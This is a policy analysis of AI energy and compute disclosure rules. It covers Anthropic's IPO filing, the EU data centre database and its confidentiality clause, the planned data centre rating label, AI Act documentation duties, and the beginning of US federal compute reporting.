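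The table of contractual obligations in Anthropic's S-1 was blank in the confidential drafts and the first public version. An amendment on 2 November filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. SEC staff can ask for such changes, but companies also make them unprompted. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Almost all of it was for computing and infrastructure.

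These figures help an investor judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but they are a poor basis for estimating its energy use. If the whole $8.95 billion had gone on chips like the H100 at $2 an hour, it would have bought about 4.5 billion chip-hours, which would use 3.8 terawatt-hours at 700 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.2. At $4 an hour, the estimate falls to 1.9 terawatt-hours. The true figure could lie outside that range because the real mix of chips and prices is unknown and some of the money went on other things.

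Anthropic's filing describes risks related to energy. Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural* (2026) reports its warnings about fierce competition for power and rising gas prices. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, quotes its warning that higher temperatures could increase the power and water needed for cooling. SpaceX's original filing didn't mention climate change. Blaine Townsend, an investment manager Raimonde interviewed, wanted the industry to provide a real accounting of its environmental effects, not just risk factors that protect companies from liability.

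Anthropic also told investors that complying with climate disclosure laws in California, the EU and Britain could take "significant time and resources", according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. Grist cites the research firm Integrum ESG, which compared Anthropic with 14 other companies in the AI supply chain and found that only Anthropic and SpaceX had not reported scope 1 and 2 emissions. California plans to publish the reports it receives under SB 253, so Anthropic's figures should become public, but they may leave out most of the computing it rents.

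### Adding AI to existing standards

One way to fill these gaps is to include AI in the reports that companies already produce, as Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, proposes. The draft creates no new standard or duty and uses almost the same four headings as the Task Force. No ISSB, EU or Global Reporting Initiative standard deals specifically with AI, so the draft explains how companies can report on it under the general provisions. In an EU report, for example, a company can treat AI as a company-specific topic.

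The draft recommends that companies disclose the metrics they use to track AI's effects, and suggests incident reports and environmental impacts as possible metrics. It doesn't mention training compute, prescribe a unit for energy or define an incident. Partnership on AI argues that many of AI's effects don't suit numerical measurement and that the available metrics are immature. This argument is reasonable for effects on human rights or job quality, but much less so for electricity use.

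Reliance on materiality is a bigger weakness for incidents. A failure that seriously injures one person may not affect the value of a trillion-dollar company, so a report for investors could leave it out. Under the EU's double materiality, the injury itself could make the failure reportable. The draft accepts both approaches and leaves the choice to the applicable law, so it would do little to make two developers' incident figures comparable.

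The ISSB may eventually produce something more specific. It maintains older industry standards that companies must consider when they apply S1 and S2, and because of AI it is considering changes to six that cover technology and communications. In July 2026 its staff recommended further work, citing the sector's dependence on reliable energy and water. A metric for the electricity AI uses, including in rented computing, would give regulators in the adopting jurisdictions a common figure to require, but the ISSB has not yet proposed one.

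## The European Union's data centre database

Companies report totals under climate rules, but the European Union also collects figures from individual data centres, including those that AI developers rent. Only about a third of the sites reported in the first round, and EU law keeps each site's figures secret.

### What operators must report

The reporting duty comes from Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in September 2023. It covers data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), enough for roughly 500 H100 chips and their servers. Any site that trains large AI models far exceeds this threshold.

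The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. A delegated regulation is a law that the Commission, the EU's executive body, writes under powers from another EU law. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. They must now report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, either through a national scheme or directly to a European database.

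Each report covers the site's total energy use, the energy its computing equipment uses, its water intake, its renewable energy and the waste heat it passes on for reuse. Operators also report server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic. The regulation requires them to measure total energy where the supply enters the site and computing energy at the battery-backed power systems that feed the servers, so operators who follow the rules should be measuring the same thing.

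The Commission calculates four ratios from the figures. A hypothetical site, for example, uses 50 GWh a year, 40 GWh of it in computing equipment. It takes in 20,000 cubic metres of water, supplies 5 GWh of waste heat to nearby homes, and covers 45 GWh of its consumption with renewable energy.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PUE | 50 GWh ÷ 40 GWh | 1.25 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | 20,000 m³ ÷ 40,000 MWh | 0.5 |
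| Energy reuse factor | 5 GWh ÷ 50 GWh | 0.10 |
| Renewable energy factor | 45 GWh ÷ 50 GWh | 0.90 |

A WUE of 0.5 means that a data centre uses half a litre of water for every kilowatt-hour its computing equipment consumes. None of the ratios separates AI from other computing. The EU's AI Act covers records for individual models.

### A third of the sites

The European Commission published its analysis of the first reporting round in July 2025, according to its page on data centres. Ernst & Young and two research institutes wrote the technical report, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres had reported, or 35 per cent.

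| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Thirteen others | 458 | 91 | 20% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |

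Estonia submitted data for three sites, but as ranges that the team couldn't use. Without Germany, the EU's reporting rate falls to 25 per cent.

All these percentages are rough, because nobody knows how many data centres the rule covers. No member state could give a full count of its sites. The team relied mainly on Data Center Map, a directory in which operators choose whether to list themselves, and consulted national associations where it could. A sample table in the same report uses another directory, which lists 529 German sites instead of 456 and would put Germany's rate at 63 per cent.

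The estimate also doesn't separate sites above 500 kW from smaller ones, which EU law doesn't require to report. Some smaller sites reported anyway, and Germany requires reports from 300 kW upwards. Only 608 of the 770 sites were shown to be above the EU threshold. Of the other 162, 101 had capacities between 100 and 500 kW, and many of the rest gave no capacity, particularly in the Netherlands.

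The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 35 per cent. If only 1,200 of the 2,199 sites were above the threshold, it would be 608 ÷ 1,200, or 51 per cent. But directories may miss some sites, because a bank that runs a data centre only for itself has little reason to advertise it. If 3,000 sites were in scope, the rate would be 20 per cent.

Coverage can also be estimated from electricity use rather than the number of buildings. The reporting sites used an average of 19.8 GWh each in 2023, or about 15 terawatt-hours (TWh) in total. The Greek trade site InfoCom cites an International Energy Agency figure of 68 TWh for all EU data centres in 2024. The reporting sites thus account for a little over a fifth of the electricity, although the years differ and the larger figure includes sites too small to be in scope.

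The second and third rounds were due in May 2025 and May 2026, but no reporting rate for either appears to be public. In spring 2026 the Commission's page listed an analysis of only the first round, and journalists covering the database that April still quoted the figure of 770.

### Figures that failed the checks

The team also tested whether the figures were plausible. One test used full-load hours, a site's annual energy use divided by its installed power. The result can't exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

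| Check | Sites flagged | Usual problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-load hours | 183 | Below 50 or above 8,760 |
| PUE | 94 | Missing or unrealistically high |
| Power per square metre | 80 | Zero or implausibly low |
| WUE | 42 | Missing or unrealistically high |

Overall, the team judged the data from 77 per cent of the sites reliable. It suspects that some operators misread the units. For example, a site with 1,000 kW of equipment that uses 5 GWh a year has a reasonable 5,000 full-load hours, but if the operator enters the capacity in watts, as 1,000,000, the calculation gives 5 hours.

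Errors of this kind would explain why the average installed power is 17,075 kW but the median is only 1,287 kW. If the average were right, the roughly 720 sites that reported a capacity would have about 12 gigawatts in total. InfoCom gives about the same capacity for the whole EU in 2025, yet these sites used only about a fifth of the electricity used by EU data centres.

Some odd values are genuine. A data centre that opened in November may have been running its cooling with hardly any servers, which gives a very high PUE for its first year. The team is designing warnings that would appear as an operator types in a figure and should catch most unit errors with little effort.

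In the database, sites of 500 to 1,000 kW had an average PUE of 1.64, while those above 10 MW averaged 1.21. The small sites were less efficient, but the gap is much smaller than large cloud companies have suggested. According to *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, by the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, these companies have argued that Europe has many small, wasteful data centres with PUEs well above 2. The data are flawed, however, and the worst small sites may be among those that didn't report.

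The Foundation also found that about 70 per cent of the energy behind the high renewable shares came from guarantees of origin, certificates that an operator can buy separately from its electricity. Another 29 per cent came from purchase contracts with particular generators, and less than half a per cent came from on-site panels or turbines.

### Why so many sites were missing

Governments caused part of the problem. According to the European Commission's technical report, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. Some operators had trouble uploading reports in bulk. Operators also had little to fear from ignoring the rule, since the Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for those that failed to report.

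Germany submitted its data late but still had the highest reporting rate of any country. It had passed its own Energy Efficiency Act in November 2023, well before the first EU deadline, with the lower threshold of 300 kW. According to the technical report, the act also requires sites that opened before July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, while newer sites face tighter deadlines and must reuse some of their heat. German operators therefore need to know their PUE anyway, which probably helped reporting, though a single country is weak evidence.

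The technical report also cites the structure of the industry as a cause. In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54 per cent of the data centres that reported. Their operators may not know what their tenants' servers can do, and contracts may forbid them to pass on what they do know. The regulation therefore let these operators report on only part of the site's server and storage capacity in the first two rounds.

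This explains gaps in a report better than it explains a missing report. A colocation operator pays the site's power and water bills whatever its tenants do. About 97 per cent of the sites that reported gave a usable figure for total energy and 96 per cent gave one for computing energy, even though most of them were colocation sites. In the first round, an operator that couldn't measure these could also leave them out if it explained why.

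### A pledge that covers 90 per cent

The industry's voluntary scheme looks far more complete. More than 80 operators have signed the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, and according to the technical report they represent 90 per cent of Europe's data centre capacity. New sites were to reach a PUE of 1.3 by 2025, or 1.4 in warmer climates, and existing sites have until 2030. Signatories also promise to run entirely on renewable or hourly matched carbon-free energy by the end of 2030. In the Pact's first reporting period, 95 per cent of them met its obligations.

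A share of capacity is not comparable with a share of sites. If the owners of ten 50-megawatt data centres sign a pledge and the owners of ninety 1-megawatt ones don't, the signatories have 10 per cent of the sites but 85 per cent of the capacity.

The difference in units can't explain the whole gap. If signatories run 90 per cent of the capacity, and the sites in the database used only about a fifth of the electricity, then most of the signatories' capacity was missing from the first round. The Pact's figure may cover only commercial data centres, which would narrow the gap. But many companies seem to have signed an efficiency pledge and then not filed the figures that the law required.

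### How each site's figures became confidential

Article 12 of the directive requires member states to make operators publish their sites' figures, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. According to the Green Web Foundation, operators say the figures are trade secrets.

Article 5(5) of the delegated regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all figures for individual data centres confidential. They must also treat these figures as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information, so a freedom-of-information request won't get them either. The database shows the public only national and EU-wide totals and averages.

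*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced the clause to two lobbying submissions. The Commission's draft of December 2023 called for publication in aggregated form but did not include the clause. At the start of 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed it in identical words. The final text of March 2024 included it almost unchanged.

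Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a legal analysis by barristers in London, notes that the two also suggested changes that the Commission rejected, and that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and papers while preparing the regulation.

Landmark Chambers also quotes Microsoft's reasons, which concerned competition and security. Microsoft argued that rivals could use the figures for each site to decide where to build, because electricity use and data traffic are higher where demand is strong. It also argued that someone who knew a data centre's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic it would take to overwhelm it, and that some sites hold government data at secret locations.

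The security argument is convincing for bandwidth and traffic, and perhaps for a few sensitive sites, but it is hard to see how an attacker would use last year's water consumption. The competition argument applies more widely, but American factories and power stations face the same risk because the EPA publishes emissions for each site. Tomar attributes their emissions cuts to benchmarking, which is hardly possible in the EU because a data centre operator can compare its site only with an average for its country, type or size.

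Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty giving the public a right to environmental information. The treaty allows governments to withhold commercial secrets, but officials must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. They must also release emissions information relevant to protecting the environment.

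Landmark Chambers describes two precedents that count against the clause. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case, even where a general rule sets criteria to guide them. In a later case, the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention considered a Slovak directive that listed types of nuclear information as secret. It found that a state can't declare whole categories of environmental information confidential with no possibility of release, as Article 5(5) appears to do.

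The duty to release emissions data may help campaigners less than it sounds, because a data centre that buys its electricity emits little on site. But electricity and water use are also environmental information, so the objection to a blanket rule doesn't depend on classing them as emissions.

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The proposal did include aggregated publication, but a ban on answering requests goes further. An official added that the Commission had received many comments and adopted a text reflecting them. According to people close to the matter, the Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. That is possible, but most operators hadn't reported even with confidentiality. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

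In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures secret. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports tested this by requesting the full data in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the response as a "wall of silence". The organisation then complained to the Aarhus committee, as its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains. The committee can find that the EU is in breach of the Aarhus Convention, but it can't strike down an EU regulation.

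### A label for each data centre

Nine days before Lighthouse Reports announced its complaint, the Commission adopted rules that will make some information about each site public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) creates an electronic label like those on fridges and washing machines. The database will generate the labels automatically from what operators already report, and the first are due by 15 August 2027.

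According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), the label will give each site one grade from A to G for its PUE and another for its WUE. It will also show the site's energy sources and whether the site reuses waste heat, provides services to the grid or buys clean power from newly built plants. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), required a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A, 1.25 or less for a B and 1.35 or less for a C.

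The biggest change after the draft was to add nuclear and other low-emission energy to the reported figures, according to Mondaq's *Regulation establishing common rating scheme for data centres*. The draft had also proposed stricter rules for renewable certificates, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. Where suitable certificates exist, they would have to match a site's consumption in 15-minute periods, come from the same part of the electricity market and relate to plants no more than ten years old. Those periods are shorter than the hourly ones that companies resisted in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The final regulation keeps conditions on time, place and age for the label's figures on new clean capacity.

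A data centre's total electricity use will not be published. InfoCom reports that everything in the database stays confidential except what the label shows, in the form shown there. A neighbour will be able to see that a data centre uses water efficiently, but not how much it takes from the local supply. Lighthouse Reports argues that efficiency ratios hide more information than they give.

The technology industry dislikes the label for other reasons. On the day the scheme was adopted, the trade association CCIA objected that it ignores engineering and geography (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). The objection has some merit. A data centre in Finland can cool its servers with outside air for much of the year, while one in southern Spain needs chillers and will get a worse grade for the same engineering. The Green Web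 Foundation makes a similar point about water, which matters far more in a dry region than in a wet one. Publishing the actual volumes would let readers allow for such differences, though the industry hasn't been asking for that.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object to the regulation and could ask for two more. They could block it but not amend it. The first two months ended in late November 2026. By early December there were no reports that either had objected or asked for more time, or that the regulation had entered into force.

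### Two data centres with the same grade

PUE gives no clue to what a site's computing is for. Here are two hypothetical sites:

| | Site A | Site B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Trains AI models | Stores company records |
| Computing energy | 800 GWh | 8 GWh |
| Total energy | 960 GWh | 9.6 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Energy grade under the draft | B | B |

Site A uses a hundred times as much electricity as site B, enough for about 260 training runs like the 3.7 GWh one in Iowa. Both sites would have the same energy grade, so nobody could tell from the grade which one trains AI or which one should concern a grid planner.

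A site's grade can get worse when it saves energy. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh for computing and 20 GWh for everything else, a PUE of 1.2. It then installs chips that do the same work with half the energy. Computing falls to 50 GWh, but the overhead falls only to 14 GWh because some of it is fixed. The site now uses 64 GWh instead of 120, yet its PUE has risen to 1.28 and its grade has fallen from B to C. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment itself.

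The database's closest measure of computing is the capacity of a site's servers, which operators calculate from a standard performance test. But according to the technical report, this metric may not capture the performance of servers built around graphics chips, which do most AI work. A better metric would help the Commission see where AI computing is growing, but under Article 5(5) the public still wouldn't see the figures for individual sites.

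### Minimum standards

The Commission wants minimum standards for data centres as well as reporting and labels. According to Mondaq, it is consulting until 14 December 2026 on standards for energy efficiency, water use and heat reuse, which would apply to new and refurbished data centres. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from an EU agency, lists the proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the Commission may have to propose the standards before the study is finished.

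The limits will also depend on the database. If efficient operators are more likely to report, the database will overstate the average site's efficiency, and a standard based on that average could be harder to meet than the Commission expects. Errors will also matter more once they can determine whether a site appears to meet a legal limit. For now operators report their own figures, and according to Legal 500 they can't challenge a grade once the database has issued it. The first review of the label, due by the end of 2028, may consider auditing the data.

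## Compute and energy records under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers individual models, unlike the EU's data centre database. It requires developers to record the computing and energy a model used, but they have to show the record only to authorities that request it.

### Who must keep a record

The duty applies to providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. On the assumptions used for the Iowa training run, 10^23 FLOP takes about 59 megawatt-hours (MWh), so the duty also covers models much smaller than the largest ones.

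The main rule, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires each provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the computing used for training and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider that doesn't know the energy figure can work it out from the computing used.

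The Act exempts open-source models from this documentation if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model poses "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. Outsiders can download an exempt model and measure how much energy it uses when it runs, but they can't measure the energy used to train it, which the developer has no duty to record.

The authorities must keep any information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some of its documentation, but not to the compute or energy figures. The data centre database provides public totals and averages, but the AI Act does not require any to be published. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

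### The 10^25 threshold

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^24, falls below the threshold. If its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would pass:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

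The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a very large model before training ends. This notification is the only compute disclosure under the Act that doesn't depend on a request. Providers of such models must also test them for dangerous capabilities, secure them and report serious incidents.

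A provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

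*Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, lists energy consumption among the factors that can lead to a systemic-risk classification and suggests that this gives providers a reason to use less energy. The incentive is probably weak, because the Act's criteria include energy consumption only as an indirect measure of training compute. More efficient chips wouldn't bring a model below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

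### The compute and energy fields

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help providers comply, and the Commission has endorsed it. Its transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a model documentation form. Here are the form's compute and energy fields, filled in for the 70-billion-parameter model on the assumption that its developer used 4,000 H100 chips:

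| Field | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | 46 days, 180,000 H100-days | 1–3 months |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Method for compute | Description | Same |
| Training energy | 3,700 MWh | Same |
| Method for energy | Description | Same |
| Inference compute on a test task | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | Same |
| Test task and hardware | Generating 100,000 tokens on H100s | Same |

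The AI Office gets compute and energy figures to at least two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude for training compute and one of four ranges for training time. Both can obtain only the items strictly necessary for their work at the time, and national authorities must request them through the AI Office. Providers that use the Code must keep old versions of the record for ten years. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the record but doesn't require it.

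A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't make an estimate because its cloud or chip supplier has withheld critical information, but it must state what is missing. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) calls this a loophole, though the foundation promotes a rival standard. The loophole matters less to the AI Office because it can estimate energy use from the training-time field, which has no such exemption. For example, 180,000 H100-days at 700 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.2 comes to about 3.6 GWh. It is hard to see when a provider that knows its chip-days could honestly claim that no estimate is possible.

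Comparability is a bigger problem. The Commission has the power to prescribe how providers measure compute and energy, but the form still asks them to describe their own methods "in the absence of" such rules. For the hypothetical training run, the developer could report any figure between 2.7 and 11 GWh if it explained its method. The form also has no field for emissions or training location. Based on the Green Software Foundation's grid averages, the 3.7 GWh run would emit about 74 tonnes of CO2 in Sweden and 2,600 in Poland, but the form would be the same in both cases.

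### Who has signed, and what the others must show

By September 2026 the Code had 21 full signatories, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so they have promised to keep records for the AI Office of much of the compute information they don't publish.

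The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs the Code. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The Commission says this route will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must do this for transparency and copyright.

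Meta refused to sign the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories either. All three companies still have to meet Article 53 for any model it covers, but they can dispute anything in the form that the Act doesn't require.

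The list of signatories is the closest available measure of uptake, but it shows only how many providers have promised to keep a record. Providers share these records only on request, so outsiders cannot tell how many exist or how complete they are.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information or for giving a misleading answer.

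The AI Office sent its first requests that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

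One set of the AI Office's questions concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Neither Mondaq nor Euractiv mentions energy or training compute among the subjects. The AI Office may have asked about them privately, but its visible priorities are security and copyright, which is understandable after a summer of security incidents at leading AI laboratories.

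The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. This could matter for energy records because an engineer who worked on the training run might spot a false figure that an outsider has no way to detect.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left Articles 51 and 53 unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Ebert and colleagues, the documentation for high-risk systems must include training compute but need not include energy use, so the compute record will come later than planned. The AI Office now also oversees AI systems whose provider built the underlying model.

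### The dispute over inference

Annex XI requires providers to document the energy consumption "of the model" but lists it under information on the model's development, so it could be read as covering only training. Oliver and Bommasani read it more broadly in a footnote to the form, counting both training and inference as the model's energy consumption. Ebert and colleagues would like the law to cover inference but doubt that it does. They warn that a provider who thinks the Code goes beyond the Act can leave the Code at any time and prove compliance another way.

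Even a provider that follows the Code doesn't have to record the energy it uses for inference. On the form, it records only the number of operations for a test task that it chooses. According to the footnote, this is because energy use also depends on things outside the model, such as the hardware. That makes sense for a developer whose customers run the model on their own machines, but it is less convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic, which serve their own models to millions of people and could obtain much better figures.

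The number of operations is a poor guide to energy use. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed for training, the 1.4 × 10^16 operations in the example would take an H100 about 35 seconds and use roughly 8 watt-hours, including cooling. But chips often spend much of their time moving data when they generate text, and at 5 per cent utilisation the same task would use about 65 watt-hours. The form also omits the number of tokens in a typical reply and the number of replies the model gives.

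Critics say the law therefore misses the largest use of energy. A popular model can soon use more energy answering requests than it used in training. If the 70-billion-parameter model handled 2.5 billion requests a day at 0.34 watt-hours each, it would use 3.7 GWh, the energy of its training run, in just over four days. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) cites an estimate that inference accounts for 60 per cent of AI's energy consumption.

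For the leading developers, though, research may account for even more than inference. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 5.7 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget and research and development 64.5 per cent, leaving no more than about a third for serving users. Similarly, Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that about 27 per cent of its spending on computing and infrastructure went on serving customers. Shares of spending may not match shares of energy use, but these figures suggest that failed runs and experiments deserve as much attention as inference. The form doesn't specify whether "energy used for training" includes them.

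### Would public figures give away trade secrets?

Ebert and colleagues want the EU to amend Article 53 so that providers publish their energy and water use for inference and the regions where they do the computing. Providers would have to report an annual total for each system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, along with the number of requests, how much energy use varies between requests, and the share of answers drawn from stored results.

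The obvious objection is that rivals could learn how a company's systems work. Ebert and colleagues reply that too many unknowns affect consumption for anyone to work backwards to the design. These include the model's size, how many requests the servers process together, and the efficiency of the cooling. A simple version of the calculation supports them:

annual energy = requests × tokens per request × energy per token.

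If a developer publishes that it uses 900 GWh a year and serves 2.5 billion requests a day, a rival can work out that each request uses about 1 watt-hour. That is 2 milliwatt-hours per token if the average request involves 500 tokens, but only 0.2 if it involves 5,000. The rival therefore can't distinguish a large model that writes short replies from a small one that writes long replies, and differences in chips add to the uncertainty.

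But the same figures reveal how busy the service is, how fast it is growing and roughly what its electricity costs. EU law can protect such commercial secrets as well as technical ones, so Ebert and colleagues go too far when they conclude that trade secret protection doesn't apply. They concede that providers may see the detailed figures as commercially sensitive. Publishing only the annual total would reveal less, but outsiders would find that total harder to check.

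Their reply also doesn't apply to training compute. Anyone who knows a model's training compute and parameter count can divide the first by the second to estimate how much data the developer used, which is a design choice a rival could copy.

Companies differ in how much secrecy they have left to protect. Anthropic has already told investors what it spent on serving customers, which is arguably more useful to a competitor than its electricity consumption. Publishing the electricity figures a year late would further reduce their commercial value, but they would still be useful to anyone studying AI's long-term demand for power.

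### A measurement method and a label

The Commission put a study of AI's energy use and emissions out to tender in 2024 and opened a consultation to help with it in April 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the results would also support the design of a possible energy label for AI. According to *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026), the consultation covered the availability of data on operations, power draw, hardware, location and data centre overheads, for both training and inference. This information is much closer to what a reader would need for a comparison than what the Code's form covers.

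The consultation closed in May. The AI Office promised a summary based on aggregated answers, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, but none appears to have come out by early December. The Commission hasn't adopted a measurement method or proposed a label. In October the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. She encouraged the Commission to deliver what the Act intended, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

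The Commission has existing methods to choose from. A G7 French Presidency overview (2026) lists one from the International Telecommunication Union and the European standards body ETSI that covers a system's full life cycle, and another from the engineering association IEEE that covers energy, water, carbon and materials. The EU has also requested its own standards, but the Bundesnetzagentur notes that these aren't available yet. The Commission's first progress report on them isn't due until August 2028.

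An energy label would need a legal basis outside Article 53 because the records under that article are confidential. Ebert and colleagues suggest the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for repairability scores on some products. They propose showing a grade like the AI Energy Score's stars on each provider's website and again when people choose a model.

### How users respond to energy figures

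Klesel and Messer tested whether disclosing energy consumption changes which large language model people choose. The 365 participants in their experiment chose between a high-performance model and a smaller, more efficient one. Disclosure multiplied the odds of choosing the smaller model by more than 12. If one person in five would otherwise choose it, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise that share to three in four. Disclosure mattered more than participants' existing attitudes to the environment.

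This is a surprisingly large effect. Klesel and Messer cite research in which households that saw how their energy use compared with their neighbours' cut it by about 2 per cent. The effect of a real label would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because someone who uses a chatbot for work every day has more to lose from a weaker model than a participant making a single choice.

The experiment also tested for moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel entitled to indulge themselves afterwards. Those who chose the efficient model prompted it in much the same way as those who chose the large model, rather than sending many more prompts, which could have cancelled part of the saving.

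But people who chose the small model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer attribute this to a placebo effect, in which the "eco-friendly" description lowers people's opinion of the answers. Participants picked their own model, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. If the label does put people off, some will go back to the larger model and lose the energy saving. Light bulb buyers can compare the electricity needed for the same brightness, but an AI label that gave energy use without a measure of quality would leave users guessing how much quality they were giving up.

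## United States federal reporting on compute and data centre power

American developers had to report training compute to the federal government more than a year before the EU's reporting requirement began. President Biden created the American requirement by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order about a year after reporting started. A second federal effort, to measure data centres' electricity use, relies on powers that Congress granted in 1974. It has moved more slowly but is still under way.

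### The compute reports ordered in 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information about it for national defence.

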